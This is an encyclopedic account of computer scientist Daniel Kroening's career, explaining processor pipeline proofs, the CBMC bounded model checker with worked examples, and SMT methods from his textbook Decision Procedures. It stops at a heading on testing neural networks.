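# Daniel Kroening's career in automated reasoning

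## Doctoral work in Saarbrücken: proving a processor correct

Daniel Kroening is a German computer scientist who builds software that proves programs and circuits correct, or finds an input on which they fail. His best-known works are CBMC, a checker for programs in the language C, and the textbook *Decision Procedures*, which he wrote with Ofer Strichman. He is now a Senior Principal Applied Scientist at Amazon. There, according to Researchr's *Daniel Kroening*, a profile on a conference website, he works on the correctness of the Neuron Compiler, which translates machine-learning models into code for Amazon's own AI chips. His posts so far:

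- 1996 to 2001: Saarland University in Saarbrücken, as a student (diploma 1999, doctorate 2001)
- from 2001: Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as a postdoctoral researcher
- after Carnegie Mellon and until Oxford: ETH Zurich, as an assistant professor
- 2008 to 2020: University of Oxford, as a professor of computer science, by the dates in Magdalen College, Oxford's *Professor Daniel Kroening*
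- 2016: Diffblue, an Oxford spinout, as co-founder
- from about 2020: Amazon

### Testing, proof and search

An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all, so tests can cover only a sample and may miss a fault. In the 1990s Intel sold Pentium processors whose division unit gave slightly wrong answers for a few rare operands, although the company had tested the design extensively. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a program or circuit meets a stated property for all inputs the proof covers. The proof guarantees only that property, so a design can still be faulty if the engineers wrote the wrong specification.

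With a theorem prover, a person largely guides the proof and the software checks each step. In model checking, the software automatically searches the system's possible states for one that violates the property being checked. *SAT-based Model-Checking* (Biere, 2011) describes a simple method, which is to generate the reachable states, check each new one, and stop when no new ones turn up. Its example is a crossing with two traffic lights. Each light shows green, yellow or red, which makes nine combinations, and the search has to confirm that the lights never both show green. If the search reaches a bad state, the path to it is a counterexample, a concrete execution that violates the property.

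Nine states are easy to check, but each extra bit of memory can double the number, and a processor has thousands of bits. Model checkers of the 1990s stored whole sets of states in a compressed graph called a binary decision diagram (BDD). According to the survey *Bounded Model Checking*, BDDs may grow exponentially, so the available memory limits how large a circuit one can check.

A proof can avoid visiting the states if someone finds an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and preserved by every step, and so true in every reachable state. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step never reaches 7. But "the counter is not 7" is not inductive, because it allows 5, and a step from 5 leads to 7. Proving it requires a stronger statement that is inductive, such as "the counter is even", which also excludes 7.

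Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced in 1999, gives up some of the guarantee in return for speed. It considers only executions of at most k steps and hands the question to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some true/false assignment satisfies a logical formula. For "(a or b) and (not a or b)" the answer is yes, with b true; add "and not b" and the answer is no. Write I(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s, s′) for "the system can step from s to s′", and p(s) for "the property holds in s". Then a counterexample of at most k steps exists exactly when some assignment satisfies this formula:

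I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ))

Suppose a two-bit counter runs 0, 1, 2, 3, and the property to check is that it never shows 3. For k = 2, no assignment satisfies the formula. For k = 3, the solver returns the counterexample 0, 1, 2, 3. According to lecture slides from CISPA, a research centre in Saarbrücken, one reason SAT solvers do well here is that they can pick a different order of variables on each branch of the search, while a BDD needs a single order along all paths, and a good one is very hard to find.

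In practice one starts with a small k and raises it whenever the solver finds nothing. Course slides from TU Graz (2024) add the catch, that this proves correctness only if one knows the maximal k that matters. Without that number, an empty search clears the first k steps and leaves the rest open. Biere and Kröning, in *SAT-Based Model Checking*, a chapter of the 2018 *Handbook of Model Checking*, accordingly place the strength of the method in refutation. (Kröning is the German spelling of Kroening's name, and many of his early papers carry it.)

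### From diploma to doctorate

Kroening came to these automatic methods from theorem proving. He began studying computer science and economics at Saarland University in the winter term of 1996 and finished his doctorate four and a half years later. His teacher was Wolfgang J. Paul, who held the chair for computer architecture and parallel computers. Paul and his colleague Silvia Mueller designed processors down to the individual gate and proved on paper that they worked.

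Kroening's diploma thesis of 1999 was a processor design with a Tomasulo scheduler, which lets instructions run out of program order. That same year, he, Mueller and Paul published a correctness proof for the scheduler. He then wrote his doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Pipelined Microprocessors* (2001), with Paul as his advisor. A German yearbook of outstanding computer science dissertations printed his ten-page summary of it.

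In his thesis, Kroening carried out Paul's kind of proof in PVS, a theorem prover, instead of on paper. He wanted every critical design to ship with a specification, a proof that people can read, and a proof that a machine has verified. Industry mostly wanted cheap automation and had little interest in readable proofs. Kroening argued that without a readable proof, everybody depends entirely on the soundness of the theorem prover and the clarity of its specification language, and nobody learns anything about the design. He rewrote several of his PVS proofs only to make the printed version easier to read.

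### Two instructions in a pipeline

A pipelined processor works like an assembly line. Conrad and Tyart, in *Performanceverbesserung durch Pipelining am Beispiel des MIPS-Prozessors*, describe the usual five stages: fetch the instruction, decode it and read its registers, execute the arithmetic, access memory, and write the result back to a register. While one instruction executes, the next is being decoded. This overlap raises throughput but creates a problem when one instruction needs the result of another.

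Suppose register r1 starts at 9, with r2 = 2, r3 = 3 and r5 = 1. Instruction 1 sets r1 to r2 + r3. Instruction 2 then sets r4 to r1 − r5, so r4 should be 4.

| Cycle | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2, no protection | Instruction 2, with a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetch | | |
| 2 | decode: reads 2 and 3 | fetch | fetch |
| 3 | execute: 2 + 3 = 5 | decode: reads r1 = 9 | waits in decode |
| 4 | memory | execute: 9 − 1 = 8 | waits in decode |
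| 5 | write back: r1 = 5 | memory | waits in decode |
| 6 | | write back: r4 = 8 | decode: reads r1 = 5 |
| 7 | | | execute: 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 8 | | | memory |
| 9 | | | write back: r4 = 4 |

Without protection, instruction 2 reads r1 two cycles before instruction 1 writes it, and computes with stale data. Making instruction 2 wait fixes this but adds three cycles. A forwarding circuit can usually avoid this delay by carrying the sum straight from the execute stage to instruction 2. But if instruction 1 loads r1 from memory, the value is not yet available when instruction 2 needs it, so instruction 2 still has to wait.

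The stall engine controls when each pipeline stage waits. Each stage's registers take in new contents only when the engine sends an enable signal. A stage that lacks an operand keeps its instruction, as do any stages blocked behind it, while the stages ahead continue. Mueller and Paul had introduced the idea. Kroening generalised it to any number of stages, allowed each stage to stall independently, and had the engine close up the empty slots left by stalls. He also wrote a tool that takes a machine with the structure of a pipeline but only one instruction in it at a time, and automatically adds the forwarding and stalling hardware.

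### What the proofs establish

Kroening modelled both the hardware and the instruction set as mathematical machines: a set of configurations, an initial configuration, and a function that maps each configuration to the next. The reference machine completes one instruction per step, which is how a programmer thinks of the processor. The hardware takes one clock cycle per step and has several instructions under way at once. To compare them he used a scheduling function s, which gives for every register R and cycle t the number of the instruction that R has got to. Data consistency is then the claim that

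R in the hardware at cycle t = R in the reference machine before instruction s(R, t).

The claim fails in the unprotected run above. In cycle 4, the execute stage works on instruction 2 with an operand of 9, but the reference machine has r1 = 5 just before instruction 2. Kroening showed that every stage of the protected pipeline receives correct inputs. The pipeline uses the same arithmetic circuits as the one-at-a-time machine, so correct inputs give correct outputs.

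Data consistency alone would be a weak result, because a processor that stalls forever never writes a wrong value. Kroening therefore also proved liveness for every machine in the thesis, meaning that each one executes any given sequence of instructions within a finite time. He remarked that the literature often left out liveness.

Two of the in-order machines speculate, meaning they predict a value, continue executing, and roll back if the prediction was wrong. One predicts whether the program will take a branch, and the other predicts whether an interrupt will occur. A single general mechanism handles both.

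The out-of-order machine uses the Tomasulo scheduler from his diploma work. An instruction that lacks an operand waits in a small buffer with a tag identifying the instruction that will produce the operand. When a result with that tag appears on the shared result bus, the buffer copies the value. A reorder buffer then releases results in program order, so that when an interrupt occurs, the registers hold the values they would have if the instructions had run one by one. Because the hardware has a finite number of tags and must reuse them, the proof has to show that no two unfinished instructions carry the same tag. Otherwise, an instruction could receive the wrong value.

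Kroening checked the proofs for the in-order and out-of-order designs in PVS. Most earlier work had verified only abstract models of complex processors, some of them impossible to build. His designs were very close to gate level, and he turned some into working circuits on FPGAs, chips whose wiring the user can reprogram.

He did try a model checker on one component. In an appendix, he used SMV, a BDD-based tool, to check the liveness of the stall engine on a 350 MHz computer. Checking five stages took about a second, and ten took 834 seconds. With eleven, the machine ran out of memory, and he estimated that 30 stages, the depth of the longest commercial pipelines, would take some 10,000 years. Splitting the goal by stage helped, as did induction, in which SMV assumes the result for one stage while proving it for the stage before. At 16 stages, induction cut the time from 37,322 seconds to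 763. But a person had to set up the induction, so the method was no longer fully automatic.

That appendix is the part of the thesis closest to the work he later became known for. His doctorate was on theorem proving for hardware, and he took up bounded model checking afterwards, at Carnegie Mellon.

### The VAMP

The scheduler proof became part of a larger project in Paul's group, the verified architecture microprocessor (VAMP). Members of the group worked on different parts of the processor. *Formal Verification of an IEEE Floating Point Adder* (Berg, 2001) covers one arithmetic circuit, while Christian Jacobi worked on the whole floating-point unit and Sven Beyer on the memory interface. *Putting it all together* (Beyer, Jacobi and colleagues, 2006) gives the full account. It appeared when Kroening was already at ETH Zurich, though he and his co-authors had done the work at Saarland.

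Kroening and his colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to verify a complete processor with the full instruction set of the DLX (a standard textbook architecture), a Tomasulo scheduler, nested interrupts, IEEE-standard floating-point arithmetic, and separate instruction and data caches. To their knowledge, it was by far the most complex processor anyone had formally verified. The processor ran on an FPGA at 10 MHz. After the proof was complete, small test programs found no bugs.

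The correctness proof for the caches depends on the choice of invariant. The obvious claim, that the data is correct whenever either cache has the requested data, is true but not inductive, because the caches reload from main memory and the claim doesn't cover main memory. Beyer and colleagues made the invariant inductive by adding that main memory is correct at every address for which the data cache holds no newer, unsaved value.

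All this took about eight person-years, more than 2,500 lemmas and 88,034 interactive proof steps. One of the eight person-years went on joining the parts, whose interfaces did not quite match despite careful planning. AI has since begun to take over this kind of proof work. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports on machine-written proofs of security properties in compiled code.

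Beyer and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. They proved liveness for the scheduler and for the functional units separately, but not for the whole machine. Nobody verified the program that translated the PVS design into a hardware description language, or the extra logic that connected the processor to its external memory. They also planned to redo as much of the proof as possible with automatic methods.

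## CBMC: checking C programs with a SAT solver

### From circuits to programs

Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, hired Kroening as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. *Bounded Model Checking and CBMC* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2018) gives the job description as "Use SAT for Software Model Checking!"

Clarke had taken a similar risk before. In the late 1990s he hired Armin Biere and Yunshan Zhu to use SAT solvers for model checking, and for ten months they struggled to improve on BDDs. Then Alessandro Cimatti came to Pittsburgh for an AI conference. Over lunch, the group realised that researchers who used SAT solvers for planning did not care about completeness. That conversation led to bounded model checking. They worked out the theory in an afternoon and spent three months on the implementation, benchmarks and paper.

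Kroening's first paper in the new job, at a local workshop in 2002, was still about theorem proving. CBMC came a year later and was at first used to check circuits. Chip companies often write a quick prototype of a planned circuit in C and test it thoroughly. They then write the real design in a hardware description language such as Verilog, with little time left to test it. In *Hardware Verification using ANSI-C Programs as a Reference* (January 2003), Clarke and Kroening proposed using the C program as the specification. They tried this on DES, an encryption standard, checking a Verilog design of about 1,900 lines against the C code found in most Unix systems. Translating the program into a formula took 59 seconds on a 1.5 GHz machine, and the SAT solver needed only seconds to show that the formula had no solution.

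That version could only compare the function a circuit computes with the function a program computes. By May 2003, Clarke, Kroening and Yorav had extended it to circuits that keep responding to new inputs and named it CBMC (*Behavioral Consistency of C and Verilog Programs Using Bounded Model Checking*). One of their tests compared a small processor in Verilog with its instruction set written in C. Kroening had proved the same kind of claim with PVS in his thesis. CBMC checked it automatically, but only for a limited number of steps.

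The C half of the tool proved useful without the Verilog half. The *ANSI-C Bounded Model Checker User Manual* (Clarke and Kroening, August 2003) already presented CBMC as a verifier for C programs. *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*, the 2004 tool paper that Clarke and Kroening wrote with Flavio Lerda, also at Carnegie Mellon, emphasized usability. The user had to supply only the program and a bound, and a graphical interface let them step forwards and backwards through a counterexample, as in a debugger.

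### The method on one small function

Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, explain CBMC with a function that tries to compute the absolute value of an integer:

```
int abs(int x) {
  int y = x;
  if (x < 0) {
    y = -x;
  }
  return y;
}
```

They first run CBMC on it without switching on any checks. The output ends in "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL", but the line above it shows that CBMC generated zero verification conditions. The code has no assertions, so there was nothing to prove, and a function full of bugs could have passed in the same way. This is harder to do by accident now. According to Debian's manual page *CBMC(1)*, versions from 6.0 onwards check for overflow, bad array accesses and bad pointers by default, unless the user turns these checks off.

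For the second run, Kroening and his co-authors switch on the check for signed overflow. CBMC first translates the C code into an intermediate program, in which every `if`, `switch` and loop becomes a conditional jump. It also inserts assertions for the checks the user has chosen. Here it inserts one assertion, just before the negation, requiring that x is not −2147483648.

CBMC then unwinds each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. With a bound of 2, for example, `while (c) B` becomes `if (c) { B; if (c) { B } }`. The `if` around each copy allows for executions that leave the loop early. CBMC treats recursive functions the same way, and copies ordinary functions into the place that calls them. `abs` has no loops, so this step changes nothing.

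CBMC then puts the program into single-assignment form, in which every assignment creates a new variable. An equation such as x = x + 1 has no solution, but x₁ = x₀ + 1 does. Where two branches meet, one more equation selects the value from the branch that the program took. For `abs`, writing g for the condition of the `if` and r for the result, the translation is as follows:

| C code | Intermediate program | Equation |
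|---|---|---|
| `int y = x;` | y = x | y₁ = x |
| `if (x < 0)` | if not (x < 0), jump to 1 | g = (x < 0) |
| | assert x ≠ −2147483648 | property P: g ⇒ x ≠ −2147483648 |
| `y = -x;` | y = −x | y₂ = −x |
| `return y;` | 1: result = y | y₃ = (y₂ if g, otherwise y₁); r = y₃ |

Let C stand for all the equations in the last column except the property. CBMC looks for an execution that obeys C and violates P, so the formula is C ∧ ¬P:

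(y₁ = x) ∧ (g = (x < 0)) ∧ (y₂ = −x) ∧ (y₃ = (y₂ if g, otherwise y₁)) ∧ (r = y₃) ∧ g ∧ (x = −2147483648)

A SAT solver handles only true/false variables, so CBMC represents each 32-bit integer as 32 of them and each operation as the circuit that would compute it. The web page *How does CBMC work?* gives x = x + 1 as an example, where each bit of the new x has to equal the matching output bit of a binary adder. With inputs a and b and a carry c, the equations for bit i of an adder are

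sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ ∧ bᵢ) ∨ (aᵢ ∧ cᵢ) ∨ (bᵢ ∧ cᵢ),

where ⊕ means that an odd number of the inputs are true. Finally, CBMC rewrites everything as a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables and negated variables, because this is the form that SAT solvers take.

The formula for `abs` has 221 variables and 203 clauses. The solver finds a satisfying assignment in about 4 milliseconds, and CBMC translates it back into an execution of the C program with the input x = −2147483648, which in binary is a 1 followed by 31 zeros. To negate a number, the machine flips every bit and adds 1. Flipping gives a 0 followed by 31 ones, and adding 1 gives the original number again. The correct answer does not fit because a 32-bit integer goes up only to 2147483647. Testing `abs` on a few ordinary numbers would miss this case.

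Some features of C are much harder to translate than this, especially pointers. Suppose the pointer p is null if some condition x is true and points to the variable a otherwise. CBMC replaces a read through p with an expression that equals a if x is false and an arbitrary value if x is true. It then adds an assertion that the program never reads through p when x is true.

### Very large formulas

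It was not obvious to CBMC's developers that this would work on real programs. In *CBMC*, an interview with Junges (2025), Kroening explained that a hardware verifier encodes a component such as an adder once, whereas a software verifier has to encode it again for every addition the program executes. If x = y + z is in a loop unwound 1,000 times, the formula needs 1,000 adders. The textbook encoding of a 32-bit adder takes 448 clauses, so this one line of C requires 448,000 clauses. Michael Tautschnig, another CBMC developer, said the formulas were orders of magnitude larger than any in hardware verification at the time.

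CBMC represented program variables by their exact bits, while other groups kept their formulas smaller by treating variables as mathematical integers or real numbers. In the mathematical integers, the negative of −2147483648 is 2147483648, so an analysis using them would miss the bug in `abs`. Peter Schrammel, the third developer in the interview, credited the breakthrough in SAT solvers in the early 2000s with making the "crazy idea" of using exact bits practical. There were no off-the-shelf SMT solvers yet, so CBMC had to translate arithmetic, arrays and pointers into bits itself.

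CBMC also puts every path through the program into one formula. The alternative, following one path at a time and calling the solver for each, takes little memory, but the number of paths can double with each `if`, so a program with 20 of them in a row may have 1,048,576 paths. In a single formula, each `if` adds a condition like g and some selecting equations like the one for y₃. The SAT solver still has to deal with all the combinations, but it can often rule out many of them at once. Kroening told Junges that this makes CBMC much more likely to finish a proof, though it uses more memory. He thought this was worthwhile because a proof that bugs are absent is more valuable to industry than finding another bug. For users with different needs, CBMC now also has an option to explore paths one by one.

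### What a pass leaves open

When CBMC finds no errors, that result covers only the executions within the bounds. Kroening and colleagues give an example in which a loop sometimes takes a lock, and releases it at the end of the iteration if a counter is above zero. The program mistakenly decrements the counter on every iteration, even if it never took the lock. The counter is an unsigned integer, so on the first iteration it can wrap round from 0 to the largest possible value. On the second iteration, the program then releases a lock that it does not hold. CBMC misses this bug with a bound of 1 but finds it with a bound of 2.

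Unwinding assertions, which were already in the first paper of 2003, detect when a bound is too small. After the last copy of the loop body, CBMC adds an assertion that the loop has finished. If an execution can repeat the loop again, the assertion fails, and the user raises the bound. If the assertion holds, no execution needs more iterations than the bound allows, so the bounded check is a proof for all executions. Without the assertion, CBMC assumes that the loop has finished and leaves longer executions out of the search.

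In another example from the 2023 chapter, a binary search looks for a number x in an array of 16 elements. On each pass it compares x with the middle element and discards at least half of what is left. At most 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and finally 0 elements remain, so the loop makes at most five passes. The bound has to be 6 because the program evaluates the loop condition once more to stop, and with any smaller bound the unwinding assertion fails. With a bound of 6, CBMC proves that the loop always ends within the bound and that the search never reads outside the array, whatever x and the array contain.

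Even this proof covers only the properties that CBMC checked. The search in the example goes left when the middle element is smaller than x, so it works only on arrays sorted in descending order. On an array sorted in ascending order it would miss most numbers, but CBMC would still report success because neither check tests whether the search finds x.

Some loops have no practical bound. The number of passes through the loop with the lock depends on an arbitrary input and could be four billion. In other cases the bound is known, but the formula is still too large. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe using Kani, a Rust verifier built on CBMC, to try to verify Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor on 64-bit numbers. The algorithm needs at most 93 passes, so a bound of 94 is sufficient, but the solver had not finished after an hour.

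Induction lets CBMC check a loop regardless of how many passes it makes. The programmer writes an inductive invariant in a loop contract, and CBMC checks only that it holds at the start and that a single pass preserves it. For Euclid's algorithm, the invariant was that the current pair of numbers always has the same common divisors as the original pair. With this contract, Kani finished in 0.54 seconds, but it proved only that the result is positive. It did not prove that the result divides both inputs, which the failed bounded run was supposed to show, because the SMT solver could not make the last step to divisibility automatically.

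The second technique, k-induction, can sometimes spare the user from finding an invariant. It assumes the property for k states in a row, rather than just one, and checks the next. For the earlier counter, which goes up in twos from 0, "the counter is not 7" is not inductive, but it can be proved with k = 4 if the counter can hold only whole numbers from 0 upwards. The first four states are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the only four states in a row that could lead to 7 are −1, 1, 3 and 5, but the counter cannot hold −1. Schrammel told Junges that k-induction and ways of generating invariants automatically had been explored in a related tool, 2LS, and that the developers were continually bringing such methods into the CBMC family. The 2023 chapter still lists limited support for unbounded verification as CBMC's weakness.

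A proof also depends on what the user assumes about the inputs. Engineers rarely run CBMC on a whole program. They check one function at a time with a harness, a small program that supplies the inputs and states assumptions about them. Assumptions that are too strong exclude real executions, and an assumption that can never be true makes every assertion after it pass. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) examined 2,005 CBMC and Kani proofs from 24 open-source projects. The median harness was seven lines long, and 97.2% of the proofs finished within the time and memory allowed. But 63% restricted the inputs, 54% set loop bounds, and 31.2% replaced some function with a simplified model. In 35 harnesses from ten projects, the property as written did not match what its author apparently meant. The proofs usually covered nearly all the code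 they targeted, but developers of larger projects had tried to verify a smaller share of their code.

### Competitions and users

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, has run the tools on thousands of programs since 2012. Under the scoring that Kroening and colleagues describe, a tool gets one point for finding a bug and two for proving a correct program correct, but loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for declaring a faulty program safe.

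CBMC won the overall category of the Software Verification Competition in 2014. According to the University of Oxford's *CBMC wins Gold in 2014 Software Verification Competition* (2013), it took six medals, including gold for programs with recursion and for programs that manipulate heap memory. In *CBMC*, Kroening and Tautschnig (2014) note that the tool had only recently begun to handle concurrent programs efficiently, which allowed it to find counterexamples in every category. It came third the following year. In 2017 it won the Falsification category, which is for finding bugs, without giving any wrong answers in that category.

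Biere and colleagues found that eight of the 21 tools competing in 2018 used CBMC or were modified copies of it, including five of the six in the concurrency category. This is probably better evidence of CBMC's standing than the medals are, since other researchers had chosen to build on its code instead of writing their own.

CBMC improved slowly. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig ran 22 versions, dating from June 2011 to December 2020, on the same set of benchmarks. The later versions were much faster and used less memory, especially on programs with pointers and dynamic memory, but performance on simple integer loops stayed almost the same. They attribute most of the progress to many small improvements and bug fixes, and the larger jumps mainly to better simplification of expressions before the SAT stage.

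Kani uses CBMC to check Rust programs. Its compiler translates Rust into CBMC's intermediate programs, which CBMC then unwinds and encodes. Delmas and colleagues report that in a campaign to verify the Rust standard library, Kani checks more than 16,000 harnesses after every code change.

### Collaborators and awards

Kroening hired Michael Tautschnig as a postdoctoral researcher in 2011. Tautschnig later joined Queen Mary University of London (QMUL) and then also Amazon, and he co-wrote the Kani paper. The many experiments behind the 2017 competition result ran on infrastructure at QMUL (QMUL, 2017). Peter Schrammel, of the University of Sussex, developed CBMC with Kroening and Tautschnig, and founded Diffblue with Kroening. Kroening maintains the code. The number of contributors was more than 60 according to the 2023 chapter, and 162 according to the citation for a 2025 award.

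The first major award for CBMC was the Haifa Verification Conference's HVC Award in 2011, which went to Kroening alone. In a statement quoted in the University of Oxford's *Daniel Kroening receives verification award* (2011), the jury contrasted CBMC with earlier verifiers that worked on artificial languages and needed people to supply invariants. The jury also mentioned several Windows bugs that Microsoft had found using parts of CBMC.

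The 2018 CAV Award, from the conference on Computer Aided Verification, honoured both bounded model checking for hardware and CBMC. Kroening, Clarke and Lerda shared it with Biere, Cimatti and Zhu. In its citation, reproduced in JKU's *CAV 2018 Award for BMC and CBMC*, the committee credits the hardware work with shifting model checking from full verification to finding bugs, and CBMC with showing that the method could handle realistic C programs.

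In 2025 Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig received the Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award for CBMC from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. ETAPS calls CBMC the reference implementation of bounded model checking for C.

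## ETH Zurich and Oxford: the textbook and research on neural networks

### Posts and honours

Kroening was an assistant professor at ETH Zurich before he moved to Oxford. Magdalen College dates his Oxford professorship from 2008, but the University of Oxford's *Six members of the Department become professors* (2011) gives the date as 1 October 2010. Both can be right if he arrived in 2008 at a lower rank, because the 2010 promotions went to people who already worked in the department.

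Oxford's verification group grew through the arrival of Tom Melham in 2002 and Joel Ouaknine in 2004, followed by Kroening, Marta Kwiatkowska and James Worrell, according to the University of Oxford's *Hardware Verification*. Kroening had already written papers with Ouaknine while at Carnegie Mellon. One of Kroening's doctoral students, Georg Weissenbacher, finished his doctorate at Oxford in 2010 and has been a professor in Vienna since 2020, according to TU Wien's *Univ.Prof. Dipl.-Ing. Georg WEISSENBACHER D.Phil*.

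Kroening's largest personal grant on record was about €1.4 million over five years from the European Research Council, for work on concurrent software, whose threads run at the same time and can interfere with each other. There were 28 such grants in computer science across Europe, according to the University of Oxford's *ERC Starting Grant awarded to Daniel Kroening*. Researchr lists four further honours, without dates: a Wolfson Research Merit Award, an IBM Faculty Award, a Microsoft Research SEIF Award, and an Inventor Recognition Award from the Semiconductor Research Corporation. Kroening co-chaired FLoC 2018, a joint meeting of logic conferences, sits on the steering committee of the CAV conference, and is editor-in-chief of the journal *Formal Methods in System Design*.

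### How the textbook came about

CBMC translates every number, array and pointer into bits. *Decision Procedures* is mostly about the alternative of reasoning about equations, integers or arrays directly. A decision procedure is an algorithm that correctly answers yes or no for every formula of a given logical theory.

Kroening and Ofer Strichman, who teaches at the Technion in Haifa, first worked together on bounded model checking. Their earliest joint paper in Oxford's list of Kroening's publications is *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters* (January 2003). The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path through a system that never visits the same state twice. If a search up to that length finds no bad state, the system cannot reach one, because any longer path to a bad state contains a loop that can be removed. The recurrence diameter therefore gives bounded model checking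 the bound k that it otherwise lacks, although this bound can be far larger than necessary. In 2004 they published again on this question, with Clarke and Ouaknine, and on a solver for integer arithmetic without multiplication of variables.

Kroening and Strichman wrote *Decision Procedures* between 2004 and 2008. In his foreword, Randal Bryant, the inventor of BDDs, wrote that results were scattered over several decades of journals and conferences, with no standard notation, and that some of the published methods were unsound. The first edition (2008) had eleven chapters, covering SAT solving, equality, linear arithmetic, bit-vectors, arrays, pointers, quantifiers, and how to combine several theories in one formula.

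### A SAT solver and a theory solver

The book's central method is now the core of most SMT solvers. Kroening and Strichman (2016), in *Decision Procedures*, the second edition, present it under its usual name, DPLL(T), where T stands for the theory. Take the formula

x = y ∧ y = z ∧ (x ≠ z ∨ f(x) ≠ f(y)).

The function f is uninterpreted, which means that the solver knows only one thing about it: equal arguments give equal results.

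A procedure for equality can easily handle a list of equations and inequations that must all hold. It draws a graph with an edge for each equation, and whenever x and y are connected, it connects f(x) and f(y) too. It reports a conflict if an inequation joins two connected terms. But the procedure can't handle an "or". Trying each side of every "or" separately can require 2ⁿ cases for a formula with n of them, and the same contradiction may turn up in many of those cases.

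DPLL(T) leaves the "or" to a SAT solver. It replaces each equation with a true/false variable:

- A stands for x = y
- B stands for y = z
- C stands for x = z
- D stands for f(x) = f(y)

The formula becomes A ∧ B ∧ (¬C ∨ ¬D). The SAT solver knows nothing about equality, so it proposes assignments that fit this formula, and the theory solver checks whether the equations behind them are compatible. Suppose the SAT solver starts by making C false and D true:

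| Round | SAT solver's assignment | Conflict in the theory | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D true; C false | x = y and y = z give x = z, but C is false | ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C |
| 2 | A, B, C true; D false | x = y gives f(x) = f(y), but D is false | ¬A ∨ D |
| 3 | none possible | | |

In round 3, A and B must be true because the formula requires both. The clause ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C then makes C true, and ¬A ∨ D makes D true, which violates ¬C ∨ ¬D. The SAT solver reports that no assignment is left, so no choice of x, y, z and the function f satisfies the original formula.

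If the formula had f(w) in place of f(y), the method would have stopped in round 2 with the opposite answer. Nothing connects w to x, so x = y = z = 0, w = 1, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 is a solution.

The answer is reliable because every learned clause is a fact of the theory, so adding it never removes a real solution. The loop ends because there are finitely many assignments and each clause rules out at least the one that led to it. How quickly it ends depends on the clauses. In round 1, the theory solver could have negated the whole assignment, giving ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C ∨ ¬D. This clause is correct but weaker, because it still allows C and D to both be false, and the theory solver would have had to refute that case separately. Kroening and Strichman therefore recommend building the clause only from the equations that produced the contradiction.

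A solver can also use theory propagation, in which the theory solver derives implied facts before the assignment is complete and passes them to the SAT solver. Once A and B are true, the theory solver can derive x = z and f(x) = f(y), which lets the SAT solver refute the formula without guessing. In linear arithmetic, experiments showed that looking for every implied fact slows the solver down overall, so solvers look only for those that take little computation to find. Kroening and Strichman also report a finding by Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli that solvers reused fewer than 0.5% of the clauses that propagation produced. It was more efficient to pass on just the implied fact and work out the reason later if the SAT solver needed it.

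### What uninterpreted functions are for

A function about which one knows almost nothing may look useless for checking programs. The book's example is a pair of C functions that compute the cube of a number. One starts with `in` and multiplies by `in` twice in a loop, while the other returns `(in * in) * in`. To compare them bit by bit, a SAT solver has to reason about several multiplier circuits, which are among the hardest circuits for it. Instead, one can unwind the loop and replace multiplication with an uninterpreted function G:

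- loop version: a₁ = G(in, in), a₂ = G(a₁, in)
- direct version: b = G(G(in, in), in)

Since a₁ equals G(in, in), the outer G has the same arguments in both versions, so a₂ = b no matter what G computes. Kroening's thesis treats the pipeline's arithmetic circuits similarly.

However, the method can fail on programs that are equivalent. If the direct version had been `in * (in * in)`, the outer arguments would be in the opposite order, and an arbitrary G might not give the same result. A proof that uses G still holds for multiplication, but a failed proof is inconclusive. The solver can then restore the real meaning of some functions and try again.

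### The second edition and its readers

In the preface to the second edition, Kroening and Strichman joke that the first had apparently sold enough copies for the publisher to ask for another. The more serious reason was that the field had changed. While they were writing the first edition, SMT had no standard terminology or algorithms, and DPLL(T) appeared only in the last chapter. By 2016 DPLL(T) was dominant, so they expanded their coverage of it and moved it to chapter 3. They moved most of the material on the older approach, which translates the whole problem into a propositional formula in advance, to chapter 11.

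They also added material on newer SAT heuristics, on solving a series of similar formulas without starting over each time, and on formulas with quantifiers such as "for all". They cut about ten pages on BDDs because SAT-based methods had mostly replaced BDDs in verification. A new final chapter covers applications in industry and in computational biology. Its software half draws on writings by two Microsoft researchers, Bjørner and de Moura, who had circulated draft notes for it at a summer school as *Applications of SMT solvers to Program Verification* (2014). De Moura, the main developer of the SMT solver Z3, also wrote the new foreword. He reports that security testing at Microsoft had used more than 500 machine-years of solver time and found hundreds of security bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

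According to the preface, 38 courses used the first edition as their textbook, besides Kroening and Strichman's own at Oxford and the Technion. Kroening and Strichman's students had to implement one of the algorithms using a C++ library that accompanies the book, and several found a thesis topic this way. Hallerstede (2022) reviewed the book for the association Formal Methods Europe in *Daniel Kroening and Ofer Strichman*. He recommends both editions for teaching and reference, and particularly praises the worked examples. He points out that readers will need other sources for a complete account of the underlying theory, and that the book's website still referred to the first edition. Of the two rival books he considers, one covers SMT only briefly and the other leaves it out.

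Kroening was also a co-author of the second edition of *Model Checking* (2018), with Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Doron Peled and Helmut Veith.

### Testing neural networks

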